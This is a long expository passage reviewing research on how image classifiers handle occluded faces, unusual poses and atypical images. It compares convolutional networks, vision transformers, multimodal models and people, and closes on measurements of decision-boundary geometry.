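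Some of the disagreement comes from readers having different but consistent habits. Wei and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network on each person's answers. For 241 of the 246 people, this copy made better predictions than the version trained on everyone's answers, with an average improvement of about 5%. They then recruited 18 more people and generated images meant to make a given pair disagree in a particular direction, with one person seeing, say, a 4 and the other a 9. Among the images on which a pair did disagree, the share in the intended direction rose by about 12%. Two careful readers could likewise differ consistently over how short a tail can be before a 6 becomes a 0.

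## Cats and dogs with hidden faces

When a cat's face is hidden, people can still see its fur, tail and outline, and few would mistake it for a dog. A network might, if it had learned to rely mostly on faces. Researchers can test for this by covering parts of a photograph and measuring how much the network's output changes.

### Covering the face

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and ran an eight-layer network, closely modelled on AlexNet, once for each position. Each time, they recorded the network's top prediction and the probability it gave the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

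The face clearly mattered for this picture, but when it was hidden, the network named another object in the picture rather than calling the dog a cat. Zeiler and Fergus printed only three such examples. In one of the other two, the most active feature map responded to faces while the probability of the correct class depended on a dog, so a network can evidently detect faces without basing its answer on them.

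They also covered the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five frontal pictures of dogs, to see whether the network's features changed in the same way from dog to dog. In the fifth layer, the features changed more consistently when these parts were covered (inconsistency scores of 0.067 to 0.079) than when random parts of the dog were (0.107). The difference nearly vanished in the seventh layer, the last before the output (about 0.069 against 0.073). Anirudh and colleagues built their graph from the corresponding layer of AlexNet. However, the test used only five dogs, and the score measures how consistent the changes are, not how large.

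For their saliency map of a tabby cat, Anirudh and colleagues used irregular patches in place of a square:

1. They divided the photograph into small regions of similar colour, six times over, with between 50 and 300 regions each time.
2. They masked one region at a time and recorded how far AlexNet's probability for its original answer moved, up or down.
3. They gave each pixel a weighted combination of the changes for the regions that contained it, with more weight for smaller regions.
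4. They multiplied the result by a second map, in which MARGIN scored each region by how much its size differed from that of regions with a similar effect. This step was meant to favour small regions.

The mouth and whiskers were the most important parts, but this result comes from one cat and one network. When AlexNet's probability for Tabby Cat fell, its probability for another kind of cat may have risen, with no increase for Great Dane.

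Covering one region at a time also favours parts that occur only once. A tabby's stripes run over its whole body, so covering one striped patch leaves others for the network to use, but covering the mouth removes the only one. AlexNet could depend on fur as much as on faces and still produce a map that highlights the mouth. The size of the cover therefore matters. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares maps of a "tiger cat" made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and uses 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the smallest square covers 0.2% of the area, perhaps one eye, and the largest covers 16%, which could be the whole head.

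Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, provide much better evidence. They too noticed that faces stood out in their saliency maps, but they then tested the idea on 3,558 pictures from 76 classes of animals, all with at least one visible eye and one visible foot. The eyes mattered more than the feet in every class, though the size of the difference varied widely. On a scale where 1 means no difference, the average was 3.82 for tigers and only 1.07 for bison. However, feet are a weak baseline, and the test did not compare the head with the torso or the fur.

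*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels also pushes a network's predictions towards unrelated classes. In an example reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 labels a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" when some squares are removed, whether the squares covered the most important parts, the least important or random ones. A small vision transformer keeps its original label or gives a reasonable alternative. So when a black patch on a cat's face lowers the score, part of the drop comes from the patch itself rather than from hiding the face.

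### A score without the face

If a network does rely on faces, simple arithmetic shows how a harmless background can become decisive. Suppose a classifier adds up three pieces of evidence:

s = 3·face + body + background

Each piece is positive if it looks like a cat, negative if it looks like a dog, and 0 if it is neutral or hidden. The classifier outputs "cat" when s is above 0. The numbers are invented.

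| Cat | Face | Body | Background | s | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face visible | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Face visible, dog-like background | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| Face hidden | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Face hidden, dog-like background | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

The dog-like background lowers the probability of "cat" by 2 percentage points when the face is visible and by 12 points when it is hidden. Together, the hidden face and the background change the classifier's answer to "dog", with confidence 0.57, but neither causes the error alone.

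The weight of 3 could easily come from training. A visible face always distinguishes a cat from a dog, so if most training pictures show faces, a network can classify nearly all of them correctly while giving bodies little weight. The body may still hold enough information to identify the animal. If its weight were 5 instead of 1, the network would give the cat with the hidden face a 0.73 probability of being a cat, or 0.62 in front of the dog-like background, and would be correct in both cases.

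In this example, hiding the face leads to low-confidence errors near the decision boundary. The classifier would confidently mistake the cat for a dog only if something else strongly indicated a dog.

### Random squares

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and set a random selection to black. With half of the squares black, ResNet-50 got 0.1% of the images right, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, got 70% right. The larger DeiT-B got 37% right with 90% of the squares black.

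A transformer lets every part of the image use information from every other part, and the later layers of DeiT-B focused on the squares that were still visible. Naseer and colleagues think this flexibility explains the result. It probably does explain much of DeiT's success, but ResNet-50's collapse seems to come mainly from the black squares rather than the missing content. In another test, they shrank each image to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 frame. Nothing was hidden, yet ResNet-50 scored 5.4%, against 62.9% for DeiT-S. The objects were smaller, which must explain some of this loss, but hardly all of it.

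Random squares also rarely hide a face. If a cat's face fills nine of the 196 squares and half of all squares are blacked out, the chance that all nine are covered is about 1 in 600. Larger blocks are more like a hidden face. When Naseer and colleagues used a 4 × 4 grid, with blocks 56 pixels wide, the transformers' advantage shrank considerably. They suggest that when so much of the image is missing, the blocks may remove every useful clue.

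### The most informative part

Naseer and colleagues also blacked out squares selectively. They used DINO, which can roughly separate the main object from its surroundings, to target either the foreground or the background. DeiT-B scored 81.7% on the untouched images and 75.5% with a random half of the squares missing. It scored 68.1% and 71.3% with the two targeted masks, but the caption that gives these figures is inconsistent about which mask covered the foreground.

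Both targeted masks lowered accuracy more than the random one, even though half of the foreground information can lie in as little as a tenth of the pixels. Whichever figure is for the background mask, hiding the background lowered accuracy by at least 10 points. DeiT-B must either use the background or do worse when large areas are black, as the invented cat classifier would suggest. None of these masks followed the outline of a face, so the experiment can't show how much of the foreground's importance is due to faces.

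### Real objects in front

A sofa arm or another animal, unlike a black square, has its own colour, texture and class. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu et al., 2019) concluded that a network that copes with uniform masks will not necessarily cope with real-world occlusion. But the test used only 500 pictures, all of vehicles, and most of the occluders were artificial.

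Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, ran a much larger test with real occlusion. They cut 88,000 pictures of objects out of video frames, covering 23 classes that included cats and dogs. Existing labels recorded whether none of the object was hidden, up to half of it or more than half. They fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, using only the unobstructed pictures. Twenty people each classified 200 pictures from a set of 552 that excluded small and blurred ones. Kassaw and colleagues excluded the results of the two people who did worst.

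| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

Swin is another vision transformer, and Mixup and CutMix are ways of training on combinations of two pictures. People lost about 15 points when more than half of the object was hidden, so much of the loss is unavoidable. Swin and ResNet-50 each lost 17. Each column covers 184 pictures, so Swin's shortfall of about 3 points compared with people amounts to about five pictures. On this evidence, the best network in the study was nearly as good as people at recognising partly hidden things, and ResNet-50 was worse at everything but not especially sensitive to occlusion.

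That is far from 0.1% against 70%. Kassaw and colleagues' figures for the full test set show how much the comparison can depend on the type of occluder.

| What hides more than half of the object | ResNet-50 | Swin with Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (for comparison) | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| A real object | 46.8% | 59.7% |
| A pasted object | 41.3% | 73.1% |
| A black box | 54.0% | 78.9% |
| A box with a zebra print | 40.5% | 75.4% |

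Swin's lead is 10 points when nothing is hidden and 13 when a real object is in front, but 32 when the object is pasted. The order of the networks stays much the same, and Kassaw and colleagues conclude that pasted occluders are good enough for ranking models. They are less suitable for estimating how many errors a model will make on real photographs, or how far it will outperform another model. ResNet-50 also scores far higher with a black box (54%) than with Naseer and colleagues' black squares. This must be partly because it had 23 classes to choose from instead of 1,000, but a single solid box may also disturb it less than a hundred scattered squares.

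The second table probably overstates the effect of real occluders. Swin lost 30 points to them on the full test set but only 17 on the pictures shown to people, from which Kassaw and colleagues had removed the small and blurred ones. It loses about as much to a pasted object. The heavily hidden objects in the full set were presumably also smaller or more blurred than the others.

How the cover is spread out matters too. Kassaw and colleagues drew grids and slanted lines over pictures to imitate fences, and compared them with solid grey boxes that hid the same share. Swin did about as well as people with the boxes at the highest levels of occlusion, but fell roughly 9 points further behind them with the grids and lines. Each comparison used only five people with 50 pictures each. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for CLIP and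 related models, which lost far more accuracy to scattered cover such as snow and rain than to one solid patch. A cat behind a wire fence might therefore be harder for a network to recognise than a cat with a box over its head, even though parts of its face are visible through the fence.

*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) tested people, convolutional networks and transformers with occluders of different colours. Occluders related to the picture's context made recognition harder for people than neutral ones did, but seemed to make it easier for convolutional networks. If this holds up, people's sense of which hidden faces are hard to recognise is a poor guide to which ones a convolutional network will get wrong.

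All these studies measure how much of an object is hidden, not which part, so a cat with only its face hidden can count as less occluded than one with its face visible and more than half of its body hidden. The doubled error rate for blocked objects in ImageNet-X has the same limitation. Real occlusion clearly causes errors, but the benchmarks don't show that hiding a cat's face causes more errors than hiding an equally large area of its flank. The best evidence for that is still the comparison of eyes and feet.

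### Models that take images and text

Recent models that accept both images and text can name an object and also answer questions about what is hidden. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus. They started with photographs containing an unobstructed object, added a computer-generated object, sometimes in front of the original one, and kept 1,365 of the resulting images. Because they had the original photographs, they knew exactly what was behind the added object. Their 4,588 questions ranged from whether an object was partly hidden to what share of it was hidden.

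Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but was well behind the three volunteers who provided the human baseline. Many models were close to chance on the simple question of whether a named object was partly hidden. Most tended to answer no unless the evidence was overwhelming. Larger models and longer reasoning helped only up to a point.

This differs from failing to recognise the object, and Liu and colleagues had removed pictures in which the object was unrecognisable. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) found that three such models matched or beat people at plain recognition but did badly on overlapping and partly hidden shapes. In *CAPTURe* (2025), every model also counted objects less accurately when some were hidden. People's average error on the real photographs was 3.8%, and the models' error was about seven times as large on the same pictures.

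A model of this kind may well identify a cat correctly but miss that its face is hidden. If a model reports occlusion only in the clearest cases, using it to label thousands of photographs will produce too low an estimate of the base rate of hidden faces. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but it would be wise to check a few hundred of their answers by hand.

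### Cat against dog as a test

Telling cats from dogs was once so hard for computers that the task could serve as a security check. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed a puzzle to keep automated visitors off websites. It showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs, and the visitor had to pick out the cats. The photographs came from Petfinder, a pet adoption service that had three million of them. People solved the puzzle 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds.

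Elson and colleagues expected computers to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving the Asirra CAPTCHA, barring a major advance in machine vision. Random guessing would get all 12 pictures right once in 4,096 attempts (2¹²), so their figure must assume more than a single set of 12 pictures, perhaps with extra safeguards. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) reports that they estimated a 0.2% chance of success for a machine vision attack, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy per picture.

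Within a year, Golle's classifier labelled 82.7% of the pictures correctly. At that rate, a program would pass the whole 12-picture puzzle about 10% of the time (0.827¹² ≈ 0.10). The classifier combined support-vector machines, an older method of drawing a boundary between two classes, and used only colour and texture. It could therefore tell most of these cats and dogs apart without any part designed to find eyes, ears or muzzles. Some of the colours and textures may still have come from the faces, or from the background, where a lawn might suggest a dog.

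Kaggle later ran a public contest with photographs from Asirra. The winning accuracy is usually given as just under 99%. At 99%, a program would pass the 12-picture puzzle almost nine times in ten, so the puzzle would be useless for blocking programs.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the remaining errors, so it isn't known whether hidden faces, wrong labels or something else caused most of them. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors on 10,000 photographs, and one person could sort those by cause in an afternoon.

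## Animals and objects in unusual poses

An animal's pose can be unusual because of its posture or because of the camera's viewpoint. A cat lying twisted with a hind leg over its head has an unusual posture and would look odd from any side. A cat standing normally but facing away from the camera has an ordinary posture and is seen from an unusual viewpoint. The contorted animals in the 2017 preprint of *MARGIN* have unusual postures, while the animals facing away in the 2021 versions are seen from unusual viewpoints.

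Nearly all the measurements are about viewpoint, because rigid objects are much easier to work with than animals. Six numbers fully describe how a 3D model of a fire engine sits in front of a camera, three for position and three for rotation. A cat's spine, neck, legs and tail bend separately, so a 3D model of a cat needs a movable skeleton and fur that stretches convincingly.

Few studies seem to test directly how posture affects classification. *PoseBench* (2024) comes fairly close. It tests 60 models on degraded images of people and animals, but those models locate points on the body and are not scored on naming the animal. The broad "pose" factor in ImageNet-X doesn't separate posture from viewpoint. A proper test would show the same animal in different postures from a fixed camera position and record whether its face is visible, since a curled-up cat often hides its face.

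### Turning a rigid object

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, 20 of them vehicles and 10 street objects such as traffic lights. They tested each one in four steps:

1. **Rotate.** They turned the object by random angles about three axes. Yaw changes the direction it faces, pitch tips its front up or down, and roll tips it sideways.
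2. **Move.** They put it at a random position and distance within the camera's view.
3. **Render.** They drew it on a plain background in bright, medium or dark light.
4. **Classify.** They ran the image through Inception-v3, a Google network with a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet.

In ordinary views at close range, Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of the images correctly. At random angles and positions, it classified 3.09% correctly for the median object. Alcorn and colleagues therefore say that networks misclassify 97% of an object's possible poses.

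Rotation only partly explains the errors. Many of the random poses also put the object far from the camera, where it looks small, and most of the correct answers came from close-up views. To separate the causes, Alcorn and colleagues started with poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one property at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table shows medians.

| Property changed | Wrong answers | Smallest change found that caused an error |
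|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Changing the object's distance hurt classification about as much as tipping it over. Some of the starting poses behind the 8.02° figure were probably already unusual, and the network may have barely classified them correctly. An 8° tilt would not usually change its answer for a school bus seen directly from the front.

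Alcorn and colleagues also report that errors carry over from one network to another. When they tested other networks on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet chose the same wrong label as Inception-v3 for 10.1% of the images and ResNet-50 did so for 27.7%. Both rates are far higher than chance would produce with 999 wrong labels available. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of these poses overall, but that is almost no evidence of shared weaknesses, because it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses.

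Training on unusual poses helped mainly with objects the classifier had trained on. After Alcorn and colleagues added images of objects in unusual poses to AlexNet's training data, its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate was still 89.2%. AlexNet had mostly learned what those particular 3D models look like from all sides, and little about rotated objects in general.

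### What larger training sets changed

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) ran a cleaner test of rotation on 38 newer networks. They kept each object centred and at a fixed size, and turned it about one axis at a time in steps of 2°. Using 17 objects, three rotation axes and three backgrounds, they produced 27,540 images. They used the 1,683 images within 10° of upright for comparison. The only animal was a hammerhead shark, a rigid model that they turned in the same way as the tractors and chairs.

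Every network did worse on the turned objects. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average drop of 29.5. That is serious, but much milder than a 97% error rate, partly because the objects did not also shrink or move.

The network with the smallest loss was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, and it had several advantages:

- **Data.** It had trained on 300 million images, compared with about one million for the weakest group.
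- **Size.** It has 480 million parameters. EfficientNet-B7, which has 66 million and trained on the same images in the same way, did only about as well as many networks with far less data.
- **Altered copies.** Its training included rotated and skewed versions of the images. SWAG, a larger network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, saw only cropped and flipped versions and did no better.

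Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer made little difference. The comparison used ready-made networks that differed in many ways at once, so it can't show how much each advantage contributed.

Training on rotated copies of images has limited benefit, because rotating a photograph of a car never reveals the car's underside. Noisy Student performed very well when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole image, but less well when they turned the object in three dimensions. All the networks performed worst on objects turned by 90°, probably because a vehicle at that angle often shows only its roof, underside or one end, while at 180° it may show a familiar side upside down.

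The background also affected accuracy. Weaker networks did better when the scene stayed upright behind a turned object, so they were probably using the scene as a clue. The best networks did better when the scene turned with the object, and on the main test they did better still with no natural scene. In a photo of a cat lying on its back on a sofa, the pose is unusual but the scene is ordinary, so the background may help a weak network and slightly hinder a strong one.

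Difficulties also multiply. Abbas and Deny found that a simple rule predicted most networks' accuracy on objects that were both turned and small:

P(correct when turned and small) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when small)

If two difficulties are independent, a network's accuracy on objects with both should be about the product of its accuracies on each. A network that gets 80% of turned objects and 70% of small ones right should therefore get about 56% right when an object is both. Even the best network got only 75% right when objects were shrunk and turned about all three axes. A photograph of a twisted cat can easily be difficult in several ways at once, but the rule may not fit animals well because unusual postures and hidden faces tend to occur together.

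Accuracy fell less on real images. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images, in ten classes, from videos that people had made by walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy. However, videos made this way don't show objects from underneath. An animal seen from behind is much more like these views than like an upside-down tractor, so a modern network should probably recognize it fairly well.

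Some errors on the rendered images were also unavoidable. When the shark's head was out of sight, Noisy Student named another kind of shark, and Abbas and Deny think a person would do the same. They had no human results to show how common such cases were.

### People and models on the same images

The human results come from *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* by Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024). They chose 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes, rendered each in 180 random rotations without a background, and ran the images through the same EfficientNet-L2. For each object they kept an upright view, an unusual view that EfficientNet classified correctly and, if there was one, an unusual view that it misclassified. EfficientNet classified six objects correctly in every rotation, so the set had 147 images: 51 upright, 51 turned and classified correctly,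 and 45 turned and misclassified.

Each image came with two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. The wrong answer was the one EfficientNet had given or, if EfficientNet had been right, usually its second choice. For the canoe, the wrong answer was "speedboat" in the upright view and "toaster" in the view that EfficientNet misclassified.

Twenty-four people took the test, in which guessing would score 50%. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds (ms) and half for 150 ms. Flickering coloured squares immediately followed each image for half a second to interrupt further processing. The participants then repeated the test with the same images and no time limit, taking two seconds per answer on average. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five vision networks and seven models that handle both images and text.

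| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best vision network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
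| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people did as well on turned objects as on upright ones. The vision networks lost more than 30 points. Claude 3 Opus scored slightly below chance, but with fewer than 100 turned images, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also have named neither option.

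The test images, like those in ImageNet-A, were chosen in a way that puts networks at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the turned views were included because EfficientNet had failed on them, and its mistake was used as the alternative answer. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the views that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on the others, while people did about equally well on both. According to Ollikka and colleagues, EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. If the test had used the two kinds of view in that proportion, the networks would have averaged about 76% (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2) instead of 67%. Even 76% is far below people's accuracy. SWAG reached only 82% on the easier views, where people were nearly perfect.

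### Why Gemini did better

Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible reasons for Gemini's result. A model that reads the two options along with the image can go back and check which one fits, as a person can. A vision network has already scored its 1,000 classes, so it can only compare the scores for the two options. Gemini may also have trained on more images, or on more pictures of rotated objects. Its training data may even have included the objects in the test, because the 3D models were available online.

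Reading the options can't fully explain the result, since the GPT-4 and Claude models read them too. SigLIP, which measures how well an image matches each label and does no reasoning in words, did about as well as GPT-4o. Differences in training data are a more plausible explanation. Exposure to the 3D models online could have helped Gemini with these particular objects, but it would probably have seen them mostly upright, so it would still have had to recognise them from new angles. Google has published too little about the training to settle this.

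On the views that EfficientNet had misclassified, rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. These changes are much too small to explain Gemini's lead. Swapping the order of the options made no difference.

Nobody appears to have published results from the same test for models from 2025 or 2026. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are poor evidence of what their successors can do. The test would also be a poor measure of a very strong model, because Gemini 1.5 Flash already scored close to the maximum. A harder version could ask for the object's name instead of offering two options, or use new 3D models that have never been online.

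### What people miss at a glance

People's accuracy on turned objects fell from 98.9% without a time limit to 69.8% at 40 ms, close to the networks' average. On upright objects it fell only to 90.2%. Ollikka and colleagues found that the views people struggled with at 40 ms often showed a long object pointing towards the viewer, such as a violin seen from one end, or hid a telltale part, such as the face of a watch.

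The reason the extra time helps is less certain. The brain may need longer to gather enough detail, or later visual areas may send signals back to earlier ones to help them interpret an odd view. The flickering squares would cut off both processes. Eye movements are a weaker explanation because people had already improved a great deal at 150 ms, too soon for movements across the object to have helped much. The vision networks, by contrast, do the same amount of processing for every image.

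People who are asked whether a confusing photograph is ambiguous should therefore have a few seconds to look at it, because a clear but atypical photograph of a cat could seem ambiguous at a glance. The online workers in Northcutt and colleagues' label audit probably worked slowly enough to recognize animals and objects in most poses.

Hurried people and networks got similar scores on turned objects, but often failed on different ones. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

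κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each observer is right on 70% of the images, c_exp is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If c_obs is 0.79, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

The five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who saw each image for 40 ms. Noise in the human data could explain part of this difference. Each person saw only a third of the images, so Ollikka and colleagues combined three people into one "observer", and people were generally less predictable than networks.

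The individual images suggest another reason. Ollikka and colleagues conclude from them that hurried people rely more on structure and networks more on detail. All the networks labeled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people saw from its overall structure that it couldn't be a matchstick. People struggled with a jellyfish whose outline could also be a lampshade, but the networks got it right, probably from the pattern on its surface. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the idea needs a separate test.

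In a related experiment, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs of cats and dogs so that ten convolutional networks would classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). No pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes were visible but did not generally fool people who had plenty of time. Participants saw each picture for about 63 ms and chose between "cat" and "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

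Of the 35 people who did the cat and dog task, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals. To test whether the alterations had just made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same patterns upside down. The upside-down patterns had almost no effect on two networks that they used for checking. On average, people were less accurate with the upright patterns than with the upside-down ones, but only 22 of the 35 showed this difference.

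In a more convincing control, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures of other things, such as an aeroplane, towards either "cat" or "dog" and made people choose between the two. People chose the intended animal more than half the time. Poor image quality alone could not have favoured the intended answer.

People who have little time to look at an image respond to some of the same details as convolutional networks. The two could still make different mistakes on turned objects, because Elsayed and colleagues deliberately searched for patterns that would work on many networks at once. Their pictures are adversarial examples, so the result is not direct evidence about natural photographs of cats in odd positions.

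### How an animal's parts fit together

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested the use of structure more directly, using animal silhouettes, which have no fur, colour or background. They disrupted the arrangement of the parts while keeping the local features.

*MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, describes two altered versions of animal silhouettes. In the "Frankenstein" version, the upper and lower halves of an animal face opposite ways but join into one outline, so a cat might have its head above its hind legs. In the fragmented version, the halves do not line up. People did much worse on both than on whole silhouettes. The networks did about as well on the Frankenstein animals as on the whole ones, and attempts to train them to use the overall shape failed.

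An older study, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, similarly found that the networks it tested could use short segments of an object's outline and how they join, but were not very sensitive to how the segments form a whole. Surface texture was as strong a cue for them as shape.

This may no longer be true of all networks. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports differences in sensitivity to the arrangement of shapes among 86 trained models, from AlexNet to large transformers such as DINOv2, so a result from one group of convolutional networks may not apply to other models. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent transformers it tested can separate an object from its background by shape, and that random textures made no difference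 for several of them. This is good evidence that they use outlines, but a model can separate a cat from its background without representing how the cat's parts are arranged.

Twisting a cat's body rearranges its parts without removing them. If AlexNet is as insensitive to arrangement as the networks Baker and Elder tested, the rearrangement itself should have little effect on its accuracy. AlexNet may then have failed on the contorted animals in the 2017 preprint mainly because twisting hid the face or broke up familiar stretches of outline. Comparing contorted cats whose faces are visible with equally contorted cats whose faces are hidden could help check this.

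## What the failures show about the decision surface

If a network classifies a contorted tabby as a Great Dane, its decision surface must by definition pass between that photograph and ordinary photographs of tabbies. The error alone does not show how far the photograph lies from the surface or why training put the surface there. Several groups have measured decision surfaces directly, but nearly all their measurements start from ordinary images, so they are mainly useful as a baseline for atypical ones.

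### The surface around an ordinary image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far 100 small photographs lay from the decision surface, and in how many directions. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes that include cats and dogs. For each photograph, they took three steps:

1. They searched for the shortest change to the pixels that made the network give a wrong answer.
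2. They searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first.
3. They repeated this, each time at right angles to all earlier changes, until they had 50.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in those values. Two changes are at right angles if the products of their corresponding values add up to 0. The table shows the share of photographs for which a change of a given length was enough to produce a wrong answer. The shares follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and one with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data.

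| Length of change | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in such a photograph, alters each value by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With ordinary training, that is enough to reach the surface from almost every photograph, and for 89% of them, even in the tenth direction. The distance to the surface grew quickly over the first few directions, then slowly. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions, rather than being isolated points as some earlier researchers had thought.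 Their 50 directions are only a sample, fewer than 2% of the 3,072 possible ones.

They also tried random mixtures of these directions, and the distance mostly grew smoothly, but they left out every mixture that reached the surface only at impossible pixel values, such as a brightness above 1. For the ordinary network, this removed up to 60% of the mixtures. The missing distances are probably longer than the reported ones, so the averages may underestimate how far away the surface is between the 50 directions.

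Adversarial training pushed the decision surface several times farther away and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%. It also made the surface flatter. Paiton and colleagues measured this by curvature, which is 0 for a flat surface and grows as the surface bends more tightly. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's architecture or test accuracy did.

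The networks classified all 100 photographs correctly, so the study doesn't measure atypical images that end up on the wrong side of the decision surface. But it does show that even a plain photograph of a cat that the network gets right is very close to the surface, measured in pixel values. This undermines the idea that confusing images stand out by being close to it. To show that cats with hidden faces are closer, someone would have to make the same measurements on them and on ordinary cats.

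Digits lie farther from the decision boundary. In a repeat of the test with 500 MNIST images, a change of length 2 was enough to alter the network's answer for 98% of them after ordinary training and 30% after adversarial training. Turning four pixels from black to white is a change of length 2. Redrawing an ordinary 0 as a 6 changes perhaps 60 pixels, for a length of nearly 8, so the network's answer changes well before the image becomes a different digit.

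### Which directions are short

The distance from an image to the decision surface depends on what the training images have in common. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which distinguished the two classes. The resulting surface depended mainly on that dimension. The median distance to the surface was 2.5 along it, compared with 102 along three random dimensions at right angles to it.

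Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how far real images had to be changed to reach the decision boundary, altering either coarse patterns of light and dark or fine detail. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the distances were short for coarse patterns and long for fine detail. When the researchers swapped coarse and fine in all the images and trained new networks, the short distances largely moved to the fine detail, so they depend on the training data as well as the networks' design.

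In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a network trained on smoothed photographs lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original ones. A network trained on the originals classified only 27.45% of the smoothed ones correctly, because its decision surface also depended on fine detail, and smoothing moved photographs across it.

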